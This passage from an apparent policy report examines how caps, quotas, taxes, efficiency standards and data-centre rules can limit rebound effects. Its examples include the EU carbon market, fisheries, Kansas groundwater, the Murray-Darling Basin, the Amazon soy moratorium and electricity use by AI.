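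The EU's cap isn't fixed in practice, because its Market Stability Reserve withdraws allowances when companies hold too many. By the end of 2024, the EU had permanently invalidated 3.2 billion of the withdrawn allowances, according to the European Commission's *EU reinforces stability and predictability of its carbon market* (2026). EcoPolitic's *190 million ETS allowances will be transferred to the market reserve* (2026) reports that the surplus was 1,023 million allowances in 2025, and that the EU is moving 190 million of them into the reserve between September 2026 and August 2027. At this level of surplus, the reserve takes every allowance above 833 million.

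If the Frankfurt data centre had opened in 2025 and nobody else had cut their emissions that year, the surplus would have been 400,000 allowances smaller, and the reserve would have taken in 400,000 fewer. The EU currently invalidates any allowances the reserve holds above 400 million, so it would otherwise have invalidated those 400,000. Companies could use them instead, and total emissions over the years would rise by about as much as the data centre had added.

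Expected demand can have the opposite effect. If companies think data centres will make allowances expensive in the 2030s, they may emit less now and save their allowances. That enlarges the surplus, so the EU destroys more allowances. Whether extra electricity use adds to emissions therefore depends on when it happens and how early companies anticipate it.

The rules may soon change. The European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* summarises a proposal to end the invalidation of allowances. If the reserve eventually released all its allowances, an extra tonne emitted today would leave one fewer allowance for later, and the total would be fixed again. Linklaters' *EU ETS* describes another proposal, from July 2026, to halve the share of a large surplus that the reserve withdraws each year, from 24% to 12%. The EU's institutions hope to agree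 on it by early 2027.

The July proposal would also loosen the cap. The cap now falls each year by 4.3% of a fixed baseline. From 2036 it would fall by 1.7%, or by 2.7% if the EU couldn't buy suitable credits for emission cuts abroad, according to HSF Kramer's *EU ETS review* (2026). *Out of balance*, from the German environmental research institute Öko-Institut, warns that a higher cap could weaken the carbon price and keep companies dependent on fossil fuels.

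### Fishing quotas

Many governments have tried to protect fish by limiting the number of boats, their engine size or their days at sea. Such limits become less effective as technology improves. Researchers at the University of British Columbia analysed more than 50 studies and found that equipment such as GPS and echo sounders had increased boats' catching power by an average of 2% a year, according to ENN's *New technology allows fleets to double fishing capacity*. At that rate, ten boats can catch as much as 20 could 35 years earlier. To keep a fleet's catching power constant, a government would have to remove about 2% of the boats every year. AI that predicts where fish will gather would make the problem worse.

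*Evolution of Global Marine Fishing Fleets and the Response of Fished Resources* estimates that the engine power of the world's fishing fleet rose from 25 to 145 gigawatts between 1950 and 2015, while the catch per unit of effort fell because fewer fish were left. According to Mongabay's *Twice as many fishing vessels now, but it's harder to catch fish* (2019), the catch per unit of effort rose somewhat in Europe and North America after 2000, possibly because of better management, but kept falling sharply in Southeast Asia, the Indian subcontinent and Latin America.

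A quota on the total catch stops better sonar from increasing it, but boats that share one quota will race to catch the fish first. By the early 1990s, Alaska's halibut boats were catching most of their annual quota in a few openings of about 24 hours each. In 1995 the government gave each boat owner a share of the quota, which they could sell or use at any time in a season of about eight months. With individual quotas, better equipment mainly makes it cheaper for owners to catch their share. Owners also have a reason to support cautious limits, because their shares are worth more if the stock recovers.

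In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), Costello, Gaines and Lynham compared 121 fisheries that had individual quotas with about 11,000 that did not. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch had dropped below 10% of its record catch. By 2003, fisheries with individual quotas were about half as likely to have collapsed as those without.

Countries that adopt individual quotas also tend to have better scientists and stricter inspectors, so the quotas may not explain the whole difference. Costello and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing similar fisheries. Catches are also an imperfect measure of how many fish are left, since they can fall because of a strict quota as well as a shortage of fish.

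Melnychuk and colleagues (2012), in *Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?*, compared 345 fish stocks under different types of management. Boats were overfishing 41% of the stocks where governments limited only fishing effort, 13% of those with a quota for the whole fleet and 9% of those with a quota divided into individual shares. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from limiting the total catch rather than dividing it. However, they found no evidence that either type of quota had increased the amount of fish in the sea, and differences between regions mattered more than the type of management.

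### Groundwater in Kansas

Pfeiffer and Lin found that farmers in western Kansas pumped more groundwater after installing efficient sprinklers. Farmers in one area, Sheridan 6, later agreed to a limit. A 2012 state law allowed groundwater districts to propose their own restrictions, which become legally binding once a state official approves them. From 2013, each farm in Sheridan 6 could use 55 inches of water per eligible acre over five years, about 20% less than before. Meters record the pumping, and the maximum penalty is $1,000 a day.

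*The Impacts of a Local Enhanced Management Area on Groundwater Use* (Lambert, Golden and colleagues, 2025) compares 169 wells in Sheridan 6 with 199 wells within three miles of its boundary. The table shows how many acre-feet each group pumped in total (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres).

| Period | Sheridan 6 | Neighbouring area |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the limit | 126,200 | 120,231 |
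| 2013–2017 | 85,361 | 113,924 |
| 2018–2022 | 88,674 | 110,593 |

Pumping in Sheridan 6 fell by 32% in the first five years of the limit, compared with 5% among its neighbours. The period before the limit included a severe drought, so some decrease was likely anyway. After adjusting for rainfall, crops and other differences, Lambert and colleagues estimate that the limit reduced pumping by 24% relative to the neighbours in the first five years and by 12% in the next five. The gap probably shrank partly because the neighbours accepted a looser limit of their own in 2018.

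Farmers in Sheridan 6 irrigated almost as much land as before but gave each acre less water. For a while, some of them also switched from maize to sorghum or wheat, which need less water.

The farmers together were allowed 114,000 acre-feet in each five-year period and used about a quarter less. Lambert and colleagues conclude that the limit never restricted them as a group, which makes the fall in pumping harder to explain. The limit may still have had an effect. The water had to last five years, and nobody knew how much rain would fall, so careful farmers would have kept some in reserve. Some farms may also have reached their own limits while others had water left over.

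#### Effects on profits

Bill Golden, an economist at Kansas State University, had predicted that farmers would lose money, according to KSAL's *Water Conservation Proves Profitable*. Five years later, Golden reported that they had made more money on their crops (Salina Post). But Lambert and colleagues, who include Golden, could not measure profits, only a saving in pumping costs of about $5.48 per acre. The farmers voted twice to renew the limit and in 2018 voted down a looser one, which suggests that any losses were small.

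The aquifer is still shrinking, though more slowly. Lambert and colleagues estimate that its level would stabilise if farmers pumped about 15,500 acre-feet a year. Farmers pumped an average of about 17,400 a year between 2013 and 2022, but the limit allows 22,800. If higher crop prices or cheaper production led them to use their full allowance, the water table would drop faster.

### The Murray–Darling Basin

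The Murray–Darling Basin covers a seventh of Australia and accounts for 40% of its irrigated farm production, according to the Wentworth Group's *Blueprint for the next Murray-Darling Basin plan* (2026). A plan adopted in 2012 limits how much water people may take from the basin. To meet the limits, the government has bought water rights from farmers and paid for more efficient irrigation in return for part of the water saved.

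Critics argue that some of these savings are recorded but not real. In the earlier irrigation example, new equipment cut the water a farm took by 15 units but raised the amount it consumed by 10. A government that had paid for the equipment could still record the 15 units as recovered for the river. If it had instead bought 15 units of water rights and the farm had kept its old equipment, consumption would have fallen from 70 units to about 60.

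How often this happens is disputed, because some of the water that used to drain away never reached a river or was too salty to use. Walker, who co-wrote a scientific review of the question, wrote that public subsidies and water trading were making irrigation more efficient and reducing the river's base flow, but described the loss of returning water as one of several potential threats to the plan.

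Irrigators say they have already given up a lot of water. Their national council says in Country News' *Projects slow water recovery* that one in three litres of irrigation water is now out of production. Both sides could be right, because water rights are defined by how much a farm takes, while the river depends on how much of that water flows back. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to a 2026 review of the plan recommends an independent check of how officials count water use against the limits. It also recommends that the government consider changing the limits to account for climate change, since a cap that suited a wetter climate may be too loose for a drier one.

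Efficiency projects have also been slow to deliver water. In 2023 Australia's Productivity Commission found that a programme meant to recover an additional 450 billion litres a year had recovered only 26 billion. An official inquiry also found that New South Wales had been enforcing its water laws poorly. The inquiry followed a 2017 television investigation that alleged some irrigators had tampered with their meters.

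### The Amazon soy moratorium

The soy moratorium restricted where farmers could grow soy, but not how much they could grow. In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign, the companies that bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy agreed not to buy any from newly cleared forest. The final version excluded soy grown on land cleared after July 2008. Soy farming had plenty of room to expand, because ranchers and farmers had already cleared 9.7 to 15 million hectares of suitable land.

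According to *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026), nearly a third of new soy fields directly replaced forest before the agreement. Afterwards almost none did, although the area planted with soy more than tripled.

Brazil's government was also cracking down on deforestation at the time. To separate the moratorium's effect from the crackdown's, *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) compared forest on land suitable for soy with forest on unsuitable land. In the Amazon, annual deforestation fell by 0.98 percentage points more on suitable land. Deforestation on suitable land also fell relative to unsuitable land in the neighbouring Cerrado savannah, where the moratorium didn't apply. After allowing for this, Heilmayr and colleagues attributed 0.66 points to the moratorium. That is a 35% reduction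 in deforestation, or about 18,000 (±9,000) square kilometres of forest over ten years.

In the state of Mato Grosso, the moratorium worked best where soy fields were monitored and farmers had registered their land, and it had no detectable effect where neither was true. This makes it more likely that the moratorium caused the reduction, and it suggests that the buyers' promise would have achieved little without the government's satellite data and property register.

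Farm groups dispute the effect. They submitted a study to Brazil's Supreme Court that found no reduction in deforestation, but experts interviewed for Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) criticised the study's methods.

#### Leakage

If farmers can't sell soy from newly cleared land in one area, they may clear forest in another or buy pasture from ranchers who then clear more forest. Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, simulated these effects in a model of world trade. They estimated that the moratorium had prevented 409,000 hectares of deforestation between 2011 and 2016, but that 53% of this moved elsewhere in Brazil. Only about 3% moved abroad, mainly because American farmers could grow more soy on existing farmland.

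These figures come from a model, because nobody can observe which clearings the moratorium displaced, but they suggest that studies of the protected area alone overstate the total benefit, perhaps by a factor of two. Leakage within Brazil was high because only 10% of the country's forest was in areas where participating traders dominated the market.

Some soy from cleared land also got past the rules. In 2018 farmers grew soy on 882 square kilometres cleared after the cutoff date, according to *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains*. Traders often buy through intermediaries, and only 45% of traders included the cutoff date and compliance with the moratorium in their contracts with these intermediaries.

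#### The traders' withdrawal

Farmers in the Amazon may legally clear up to 20% of their land, and many resented a private agreement that was stricter than the law. Mato Grosso and other states responded by withdrawing tax benefits from companies that took part. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil’s agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026) reports that the traders' association left the moratorium in January 2026, along with companies such as Bunge and Cargill.

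On August 12 the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional, but it also upheld the state laws that penalise companies for joining. The traders' association welcomed the ruling but referred to the moratorium in the past tense (Sa Pessoa, *Contradictions found in Brazil’s goal to slow soy production, Amazon deforestation*). Brazil's competition authority then closed an investigation into whether the agreement had been a cartel (MLex, *Brazil’s CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling*, 2026). Companies can therefore legally revive the agreement, but they would risk losing their tax benefits.

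Rausch and colleagues forecast that ending the moratorium will lead to 1.4 million hectares of additional deforestation over ten years, with a margin of error of about half that. They assumed that the agreement's past effect would have continued. WWF-Switzerland funded the work, and some of the researchers belong to organisations that had defended the moratorium. It is too early to judge the forecast. Deforestation was at its lowest level in a decade when the court ruled, but the traders had left only seven months earlier.

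### Which harms can governments cap?

The most effective of these limits applied to something officials could measure and that was close to the harm, such as sulphur leaving a chimney or fish landed at a port. Limits on boats were less effective because better equipment let each boat catch more. In the Murray–Darling Basin, farms can consume more water without exceeding the limit on how much they take.

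Someone also has to benefit from keeping to the limit. American power companies could sell their spare permits, and Kansas farmers were protecting the water under their own land. The soy traders had their reputations to protect, but they left the agreement once staying in it threatened their tax benefits.

Limits are easier to introduce before production gets cheaper. Congress passed the sulphur cap more than four years before it took effect, which gave power companies time to prepare. If a government capped T-shirt sales at 100 only after AI had lowered the price to $7, the price would go back up to $10, and buyers and manufacturers would object. The Kansas farmers accepted a limit long after they had bought efficient sprinklers, but by then their water table had been falling for years.

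Fraud and cyberattacks don't meet these conditions. They are already illegal, so the limit is zero, and criminals don't report their totals or buy permits. Oil extraction is easy to measure, but if only one country limits it, the price rises and producers elsewhere pump more. Trading permits also works badly where location matters, as with forests.

Electricity for AI is well suited to a cap, because utilities already meter it and power stations can measure their emissions. But most of the world's data centre electricity use is in the United States and China. The United States has no national cap on carbon dioxide, and China's national carbon market has so far limited emissions per unit of output, so total emissions can still grow with production.

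## Taxes, efficiency standards and rules for data centres

Where no cap exists, a government can still stop an efficiency gain from increasing use by taxing away the saving. Suppose a new car needs 20% less fuel per kilometre. If a tax raises the price of fuel by 25%, each kilometre costs as much as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), so the owner has no new reason to drive further. To set this tax, the government needs to know how much efficiency has improved but not how strongly drivers respond to price.

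In the next table, petrol costs $2 a litre at first, and half of that is tax.

| Per 100 km | Old car, old tax | New car, old tax | New car, higher tax | Old car, higher tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel used (litres) | 8.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Price per litre | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| **Cost to the driver** | **$16.00** | **$12.80** | **$16.00** | **$20.00** |
| Tax paid | $8.00 | $6.40 | $9.60 | $12.00 |

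The tax per litre has to rise by 50% to make petrol 25% more expensive. Someone who buys the new car then pays the same per kilometre as before, and the government collects an extra $1.60, which is what the saved fuel would have cost to produce.

The tax cancels direct rebound, but the $1.60 can still cause indirect rebound. If the government uses it to cut income tax, households will spend the money on other things. If the government spends it on clean power instead, most of this rebound would be avoided. *How to deal with the rebound effect?* (Font Vivanco, Kemp and van der Voet, 2016) describes a French scheme that taxed high-emission cars and used the money to subsidise cleaner ones. New cars emitted less per kilometre, but total emissions rose because people bought more cars and drove them further. The economists who evaluated the scheme thought different rates could have reduced emissions.

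A fuel tax is poorly suited to offsetting savings in time or labour. In the earlier example, an hour's drive used $5 of petrol and $20 worth of the driver's time. If a driverless car halves the burden of that time, the trip becomes $10 cheaper, and a tax would have to triple the price of petrol to offset the saving.

### Taxes for a whole economy

To cancel economy-wide rebound, a tax also has to offset the extra growth that efficiency causes. In *Policy strategies to tackle rebound effects*, Freire-González and Ho (2022) used a general equilibrium model of Catalonia in which producers became 5% more energy-efficient every year for 20 years. Without a tax, rebound was 83% in the first year and 161% in the twentieth, partly because the accumulating gains raised incomes. A 1.6% tax on energy producers' sales cancelled rebound at first, but the rate had to reach 3.6% by the end. A carbon tax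 had to rise from €5.60 to €9.35 per tonne.

In the simulation of Catalonia, the efficiency gains raised GDP by 0.77% after 20 years with the energy tax and by 0.60% without it. The government used the tax revenue to cut other taxes, including those on capital, which encouraged investment. Freire-González (2020) calculated in *Energy taxation policies can counteract the rebound effect* that a 3.76% energy tax would cancel an 83% rebound in Spain.

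These taxes look low beside the simple calculation for cars, in which the first year's gain alone would require a 5% higher energy price. Other studies have produced much higher figures. Font Vivanco and colleagues cite a study of Austrian households that put the necessary taxes at 7% for motor fuel, 60% for electricity and 80% for heating. Saunders's estimates for American industries ranged from about 10% to over 300%. Saunders was trying to offset the rebound from past efficiency gains, which explains some of the difference, but the range is too wide for a finance ministry to pick a rate from a model with confidence. The ministry could start with a low tax and raise it if energy use failed to fall as expected.

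### Why fuel taxes lag behind efficiency

A higher petrol tax is a political problem because it applies to every driver at once, but only those with a new car have a fuel saving to offset it. Drivers who can't afford a new car pay $4 more per 100 km, as the last column of the petrol table shows.

Britain has frozen its main rate of fuel duty since 2011 (OBR, *Fuel duties*). In March 2022 it also cut the duty by 5 pence a litre for one year, and then kept extending the cut. The government had planned to start reversing the cut in September 2026 but postponed the first increase until January 2027 (IFS, *Response to today's announcement on road and fuel taxation*, 2026), after the conflict with Iran had pushed up pump prices (RAC Foundation, *Fuel duty rise postponed*, 2026). The OBR, the government's budget watchdog, estimates that the freezes will have cost £120 billion by 2026–27 (Business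 Motoring, *Autumn Budget 2025*).

A rise in oil prices discourages driving as much as a tax that adds the same amount to the pump price, so postponing a fuel duty increase during a price surge need not cause rebound. But governments also kept the duty unchanged in years when oil was cheap.

The US Congress last raised the federal petrol tax in 1993, to 18.4 cents a gallon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Federal Gas Tax*. Inflation has since eroded more than half of its value. Better engines also reduce the tax per mile. A driver who switches from a car that does 20 miles per gallon to one that does 25 pays 0.74 cents per mile instead of 0.92.

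The European Union has also done little about rebound. Font Vivanco and colleagues found 35 EU legal documents that mentioned it, but none was binding. Officials often cited the uncertainty of the estimates as a reason to wait. Font Vivanco and colleagues suspect that politicians simply prefer efficiency policies because these let them promise both lower emissions and economic growth, while a tax means openly asking people to consume less. The estimates are uncertain, but the UK still subtracted 15% from the savings it expected from home insulation, and Ireland subtracted 70% for poor households.

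### How much carbon prices reduce emissions

Few governments have designed a tax to cancel rebound, but many have put a price on carbon. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon taxes and trading systems. On average, emissions were 10.4% lower than they would have been without the carbon price.

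That average is probably too high, because studies that find a clear effect are more likely to be published. When Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues kept only the 30% or so of estimates that were precise enough to detect a realistic effect, the average reduction fell to 6.8%. They also judged that 46% of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, for instance because of a badly chosen comparison group, but leaving those studies out hardly changed the average.

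British Columbia introduced a carbon tax in 2008 and returned most of the revenue through cuts in other taxes. Seven studies of the tax imply that it cut emissions by 5.4%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 9.6%. The tax averaged only about $18 a tonne in the years studied. The province scrapped it for consumers in 2025, and Australia had earlier repealed its carbon tax after two years.

Differences in carbon price did not explain why some systems worked better than others. Cheap ways to cut emissions may have been more common in some places, such as the Chinese regions whose trial schemes cut them by 13.1%. Only nine of the studies measured how emissions respond when an existing carbon price changes. *Carbon pricing works*, a press release from PIK, a Potsdam climate institute that took part in the research, adds that the evaluations don't yet cover the recent steep rise in carbon prices.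 They are therefore good evidence that a modest price reduces emissions by several percent, but a poor basis for predicting the effect of a high price.

Growth can also quickly offset a reduction of 5–10%. If emissions would otherwise rise by 17% a year, as data centres' electricity use did in 2025, they would return to their original level about eight months after a one-off cut of 10%.

### Congestion charges

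A congestion charge raises the cost of a trip, whatever fuel the car uses. It can therefore limit the extra traffic from a technology that saves drivers' time, and a city can also apply it to driverless cars running empty. When some drivers leave a busy road, the others move faster, which attracts new drivers. This happens with ordinary road improvements, but a congestion charge can prevent it by making the trip cost more.

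Stockholm provides an unusually clear test because it charged drivers from January to July 2006, stopped, and started again in August 2007. During the trial, traffic into and out of the inner city fell by about a fifth. Most of the lost traffic came back when the charge ended and disappeared again when it returned. The economist Jonas Eliasson and colleagues found that the reduction had lasted at least five years.

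London introduced a £5 daily congestion charge in 2003. Transport for London, which runs the scheme, reported that traffic entering the zone fell by 18% and delays by about 30%. Within five years delays were as bad as before the charge, although fewer vehicles were entering the zone. Transport for London blamed roadworks and its own decisions to give more road space to buses and pedestrians.

In January 2025, New York began charging most cars $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan. The city's transit agency counted about 11% fewer vehicles in the first year, but one year is too short to show whether the effect will last.

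None of these charges cancelled the effect of a particular efficiency gain. But drivers responded to a charge of a few dollars, and in Stockholm they kept responding over time.

### Efficiency standards on their own

Efficiency standards are more popular than taxes, and they usually save energy despite some rebound. American refrigerator standards, described earlier, reduced the electricity use of a typical new model by far more than people's preference for larger fridges increased it.

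The next table compares an efficiency standard for cars with a fuel tax. It assumes that driving has an elasticity of 0.3 with respect to the fuel cost per kilometre, and that the tax alone doesn't lead anyone to buy a different car.

| Policy | Distance driven | Total fuel use |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 20% less fuel per km | +7% | −14% |
| Tax: fuel costs 25% more | −6% | −6% |
| Both | No change | −20% |

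With the standard alone, rebound is about 28%, so most of the saving remains. The tax brings back the rest.

Frondel and Vance, in *For efficiency, tax energy*, are more critical of standards. Using German households' travel diaries from 1997 to 2012, they found that drivers respond to better fuel efficiency about as strongly as to cheaper fuel. They conclude that standards undermine fuel taxes by encouraging the driving that the taxes discourage. They are right about the distance driven, as the table shows, and distance matters for accidents and congestion. But total fuel use still falls as long as the elasticity is below 1, and even the high German estimate mentioned earlier was 0.46.

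In *Rebound effects*, Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt) suggests another remedy, which is to set standards strict enough to reach the target despite rebound. At an elasticity of 0.3, cars would have to use 27% less fuel per kilometre to cut total fuel use by 20%. The standard needed to reach the target becomes very demanding as the elasticity approaches 1, and above 1 no standard can reach it.

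An efficiency standard for data-centre cooling would normally cause little rebound, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. But it might save no electricity where companies are waiting for grid connections, as explained earlier.

### Taxing electricity for AI

It is also hard to reduce AI use with an energy tax, because electricity is a small share of AI's costs. On the IEA figures used earlier, a kilowatt of data centre capacity costs about $9,000 a year to build and equip, plus $700 for electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A carbon tax of $50 a tonne would add about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour if the electricity came from gas. That is $175 a year, or 1.8% of the total cost. With an elasticity of 1, customers would use about 1.8% less AI.

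Cancelling the rebound from better software would take a far higher tax. If a new model needs half as much chip time, each task costs half as much. To restore the old cost, a tax would have to raise the price of electricity 15-fold, to about $1.19 per kilowatt-hour, which no government is likely to consider.

Kunkel and colleagues likewise argue that carbon prices have been too low to change how people use AI, and warn that companies could avoid them by moving their computing to data centres abroad. They propose extending carbon border adjustments, which charge importers for the emissions from making a product, to computing hardware and digital services. Tracing which data centre answered a customer's question would be much harder than inspecting a shipment of steel at customs.

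A moderate carbon tax could still reduce emissions from AI by changing where the electricity comes from. An extra 2 cents per kilowatt-hour would add little to the cost of an AI answer, but it would put a gas plant at a large disadvantage to a competing wind farm.

### Rules for new data centres

Some governments have regulated data centres directly. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to the national statistics office. By then the grid operator had largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator set conditions for new connections. A new data centre must provide generators or batteries that can match its demand, and after a transition period at least 80% of its electricity must come from additional renewable sources in Ireland. These conditions raise the cost of building but do not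 limit total electricity use. The restrictions around Dublin didn't stop consumption from rising, partly because companies that already had a connection could keep adding servers.

Singapore comes closest to a cap. It stopped approving data centres in 2019, and since 2022 it has allocated small amounts of new capacity to companies that meet its efficiency conditions. The first round, in 2023, granted 80 megawatts to four applicants. The second, opened in December 2025, offered at least 200 megawatts and asked applicants to use low-carbon energy for at least half of their supply. Meanwhile, companies built large data centres across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor. Cheap land and power would have attracted some of them anyway, but Singapore's limits probably moved a good deal of electricity use to Malaysia, where more of the power comes from coal.

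European Union policy on data centres mostly consists of measuring their energy and water use. Since 2024 the EU has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report this use every year, and it has been working on a rating scheme based on these reports. A rating may help customers choose an efficient data centre, but it doesn't limit how many data centres an operator builds.

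#### The American ballot measures

In November 2026, voters in ten American states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres and approved 40, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The successful measures include bans, temporary moratoriums and limits on location (Williams 2026, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*). Voters were worried about electricity bills and local control (Betz 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*) and about pollution (Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

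A local ban protects the town from noise and competition for its water. It reduces national electricity use only if the developer can't find another site, and most American towns have no such ban. The votes are too recent for any effect on electricity use to show in the data.

State policy could have a larger effect. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) reports that the new governor of Texas called during the campaign for a moratorium until legislators can agree on restrictions. The state's new senator wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres, worth a projected $3.3 billion. If Texas's 6.25% sales tax applied to the full cost of building and equipping a data centre, it would add about $560 a year per kilowatt. That is three times as much as the $50 carbon tax would add, but the sales tax would be the same whether the data centre ran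 on wind or gas.

The table summarises how the four approaches affect electricity use.

| Rules | Limit total use? | Raise its cost? | Move it elsewhere? | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | No | Yes | Possibly | Use kept rising under the earlier restrictions; too early for the new conditions |
| Singapore | Largely, by rationing new capacity | Yes | Yes, probably to Malaysia | Little new capacity in Singapore, rapid growth in Johor |
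| European Union | No | Barely | Unlikely | Better data, but no demonstrated saving |
| US ballot measures | Only locally | Possibly | Probably | None yet |

### Proposals for AI

Luccioni and colleagues consider how a society with a limited energy or emissions budget might divide it between uses of AI, for example by favouring those that serve national security or the UN's sustainable development goals over personalised advertising. Like any cap, a binding budget would prevent backfire within its limits. But officials would have to decide which uses matter most, and the same model may both write advertisements and summarise medical papers. Tradable permits would avoid this problem by leaving the choice to buyers, though advertisers might well outbid hospitals.

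Requirements for clean power are meant to reduce the harm from growing AI use without limiting the growth. Their effect depends largely on whether the power is new. Suppose a grid gets 100 units of electricity from wind and 100 from gas, and a data centre adds demand for 50 more. If its owner buys 50 units of the existing wind power, other customers need more gas, and gas generation rises to 150. If the owner pays for new wind farms that produce 50 units, gas generation can stay at about 100. Ireland's condition therefore specifies additional renewable power. Even then, the wind doesn't always blow when the servers need electricity, and the backup generators that Ireland requires may burn gas.

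Disclosure is the least restrictive proposal. Luccioni and colleagues suggest energy ratings for AI models, similar to those for appliances, but note that no central authority exists to run them. Like Kunkel and colleagues, they also want companies to report the harm caused by uses of their AI, such as finding oil. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) recommends replacing companies' own reports with independent verification. It also recommends requiring an assessment of social benefits against environmental harm before a company releases a model or expands its infrastructure on a large scale. Such an assessment could stop a clearly wasteful project. But rebound depends on how millions of customers respond after the release, and nobody can yet forecast that well enough to approve or reject a model on that basis.

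### Pricing the harm instead of AI

One objection to any rule aimed at AI is that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from powering a chatbot or a tumble dryer. Luccioni and colleagues discuss a version by Daniel Castro, who sees no more reason to worry about the energy used for AI than about the energy used for watching television. They reply that AI already does considerable environmental harm, that some uses of energy are more necessary than others, and that AI could transform the economy in ways television can't.

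This reply justifies paying attention to AI, but not charging it more than others for the same emissions. Suppose a data centre produces $300 of value from a megawatt-hour and a factory produces $100. If an AI budget stops the data centre from using that megawatt-hour, society loses $300. A carbon price on both would lead the factory to cut back first, reducing emissions by the same amount but losing only $100. A tax on tokens would be even less precise, because it would charge the same for a token made with solar power as for one made with coal.

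The T-shirt example shows how much society could lose by restricting AI itself. AI saves $3 of labour per T-shirt, and sales rise from 100 to 120 if nobody intervenes. The table gives the net benefit to society compared with no AI, for two levels of external damage per T-shirt. It counts tax revenue as a benefit and assumes that demand is linear and that displaced workers find equally valuable work.

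| Policy | Damage of $1 per T-shirt | Damage of $5 per T-shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI in T-shirt production | $0 | $0 |
| Allow AI, no tax | +$310 | +$230 |
| Allow AI, $3 tax to cancel the price cut | +$300 | +$300 |
| Allow AI, tax equal to the damage | +$313 | +$313 |

A ban has the worst result in both columns. The tax that cancels the price cut beats doing nothing only when the damage is large. If a T-shirt causes $1 of damage, a $3 tax prevents sales that would have been worth more than the harm. If it causes $5 of damage, even the original 100 sales were too many, and a $5 tax would reduce sales to about 87. So the best tax depends on the damage per unit, and a government could set it without knowing whether AI, cheaper cotton or a new fashion had increased sales.

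The case for pricing harm directly is weaker when governments won't do it. The United States has no national carbon price, and a rule that makes new data centres pay for new clean power may be easier to pass than a tax on everyone's electricity. Such a rule could do more good than a tax that would be better policy but never becomes law. Some harms are also specific to data centres, such as the cost of new power lines that serve only them, and charging data centre owners for these harms does not single out AI unfairly.
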